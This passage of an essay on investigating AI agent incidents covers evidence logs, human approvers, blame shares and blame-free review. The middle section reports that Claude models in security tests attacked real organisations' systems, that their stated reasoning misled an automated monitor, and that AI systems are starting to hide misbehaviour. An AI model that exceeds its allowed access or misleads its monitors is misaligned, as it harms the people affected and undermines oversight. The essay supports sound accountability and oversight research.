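| Approvals, with what was on the screen and for how long | How much control the approver had | Company using the agent |
| Test results, known faults and safety decisions | What the developer knew beforehand | Developer |
| Reasons for decisions and the order of checks | Which error took effect | Benefits office |
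| Letters, payments and court papers | Why the landlord filed, and when | Landlord, tenant and court |

The first five rows cover the technical and organisational context that Sidhu and colleagues want companies to preserve. They note that companies may be unable to record everything a user supplied, and that keeping more data creates privacy risks. Incident report forms differ in how they cover causes. On the Commission's form, reporters describe what went wrong and give the likely cause, leaving the root cause for the final report. On the OECD's form, they state whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and there are separate categories for human error, misuse and overreliance.

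Delay makes the gaps worse. The AI Act requires companies to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, which is too short for the tenant's eight-month case. The developer also may not hear about the eviction. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Those incidents were faults in computer services, which are far easier to detect than a lost home. A developer could partly solve both problems by asking tenants for permission to contact them a year later and keeping the logs until then.

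Agents may also tamper with the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up misbehaviour. METR's *Updates* says companies should therefore treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security. This means an agent should not be able to edit its own log.

### Anthropic's review of its own models

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, a detailed example of a developer's review. In four incidents, Claude models taking part in security tests gained access to real organisations' systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment had left a connection open.

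A simple model describes the causes:

harm = open connection and harmful conduct by the model

Each factor passes the but-for test. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, but it also holds that a model should behave well when other safeguards fail. It calls the configuration error the "proximate cause" and the model's behaviour a second failure that the error exposed. These labels don't show how much each contributed, and the assessment sensibly assigns no percentages. Another condition was that the test instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

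In July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic described three of the incidents and judged them closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgment and said it should not have relied so heavily on what a model wrote about its beliefs.

The main evidence came from reruns of the most serious incident. At one point in the run, the researchers added signs that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged that they might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent, but it still took the harmful step in roughly 45 per cent, about as often as before. If it had been acting on a mistaken belief that the systems were not real, weakening that belief should have made the harmful step rarer. But the model abandoned its original route when it was told outright in a message that a system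 was real, so its beliefs had some influence once no doubt remained.

In another incident, a model stopped its attack after identifying its surroundings as real. A reviewer who had read only that transcript might have praised the model's caution, but it continued the attack in most reruns.

The stated reasons also misled an automated monitor. In the most serious incident, it flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50 per cent when the researchers removed the reasoning. Human reviewers could guard against this by having someone assess the actions before reading the agent's explanation.

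Anthropic found no single root cause of the behaviour in training, but it did find a likely contributor. Before release, it had chosen a version of the model trained without certain exercises that reward stopping at legitimate limits, partly because staff found that version more usable. Researchers later continued training from the same midpoint with a broader set of such exercises. The resulting model had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. This supports the link between the exercises and biased reasoning, but does not show that including them would have prevented the incident. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake "stemming from imperfect information", which rightly separates the quality of the decision from what the company learned later.

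Anthropic acknowledges that the reruns could not fully reproduce the original environments, and that language models simulated some of the responses and graded most of the results.

Outside reviewers can check and dispute Anthropic's reading of what the model did in the most serious incident, because the company released the full transcript. They would need access to the company to check the training experiments, the analysis of the model's internal activity or the search for other incidents. The search matters because Anthropic's first one missed the fourth incident. Anthropic found that incident while collecting transcripts for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

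Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate independently for an initial eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff, who may share confidential information. These terms are generous, but what METR can publish will also matter. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers a different subject, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

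An earlier review at OpenAI shows how much reviewers depend on the access a company gives them. METR (2026) planned to spend two days at the company but returned twice, first to clear up questions about the data and then because the set of transcripts was incomplete. Redwood Research, which worked on the same investigation, reports that OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts. But the reviewers could not run the model mainly responsible, so they could not test what it would have done in slightly different circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

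### The person who approved the step

Many companies require a person to approve an agent's important actions, and that person is an obvious one to blame when something goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people in this position often take the blame for systems they barely control. The term refers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

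Experiments support part of her argument. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes of cars in which a human and a machine shared control. When both made a mistake, people blamed the human more. There is also good evidence that approvers find it hard to catch a machine's errors. In a 1999 flight-simulation study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students with an automated aid noticed only 59 per cent of the events that the aid failed to flag, while students without an aid noticed 97 per cent of them.

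The Uber crash only partly fits the pattern. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But she could have braked, and watching the road was her job. The board found that Uber had not dealt with predictable inattention, which explains her failure but does less to excuse it.

The human does not always take all the blame. The Miami jury that blamed the Tesla driver also assigned a third of the fault to the company. Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they cannot show how common it is.

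An approval step can also reduce a developer's share of the blame on paper without making anyone safer. Suppose a housing adviser has to approve the tenant's claim, and would have had the claim completed if the adviser had noticed the missing document. With *P* for the adviser's approval, the rule becomes

*E* = *L* and ((*A* and *P*) or *C*)

The assistant's Shapley value falls from 1/6 to 1/12, and the adviser also gets 1/12. The officer's share rises from 1/6 to 1/4, although the officer did nothing different. The developer would get the reduction in the assistant's share even if the adviser had 200 claims to approve in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than two and a half minutes for each.

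A reviewer can use a substitution test, an idea from aviation safety, to find out whether the adviser had real control. Twenty other advisers look at the same screen, under the same time pressure, without knowing what happened. If 17 of them approve the claim, replacing the adviser would achieve very little, and the developer should redesign the screen. If only two approve it, the reviewer has reason to ask what this adviser did differently. The reviewer should also ask whether advisers can reject claims without being punished for working slowly.

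### Blame-free review and liability

People who expect punishment have a reason to hide mistakes, so aviation separates learning from blame. The US National Transportation Safety Board does not determine liability, and federal law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages, though courts can still hear the underlying facts. Pilots can report their own errors confidentially to NASA. If they do so within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations.

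A blame-free review does not by itself help the tenant, who needs somewhere to live. It may also remove a company's financial reason to prevent the next accident. Protection from blame makes sense for an officer who typed the wrong figure, but it is harder to justify for a company that kept selling an agent it knew omitted documents.

Evidence from medicine suggests that openness and compensation can go together. The University of Michigan's health system began to investigate errors promptly, tell patients about them and offer payment when its care was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. The study compared one institution before and after the change, so other changes may explain some of the fall, but the results count against the fear that admitting mistakes must lead to many more lawsuits.

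Reviews of incidents involving AI agents should probably protect people's statements but not the records. The benefits officer and the developer's engineers could speak to a reviewer without their words becoming evidence against them, except in cases of deliberate wrongdoing. The agent's trajectory, the test results and the office's decision record would remain available to the tenant's lawyer. The developer could not then hide a damaging log by giving it to a safety review, and the tenant could claim compensation before the reviewer decided who was at fault.
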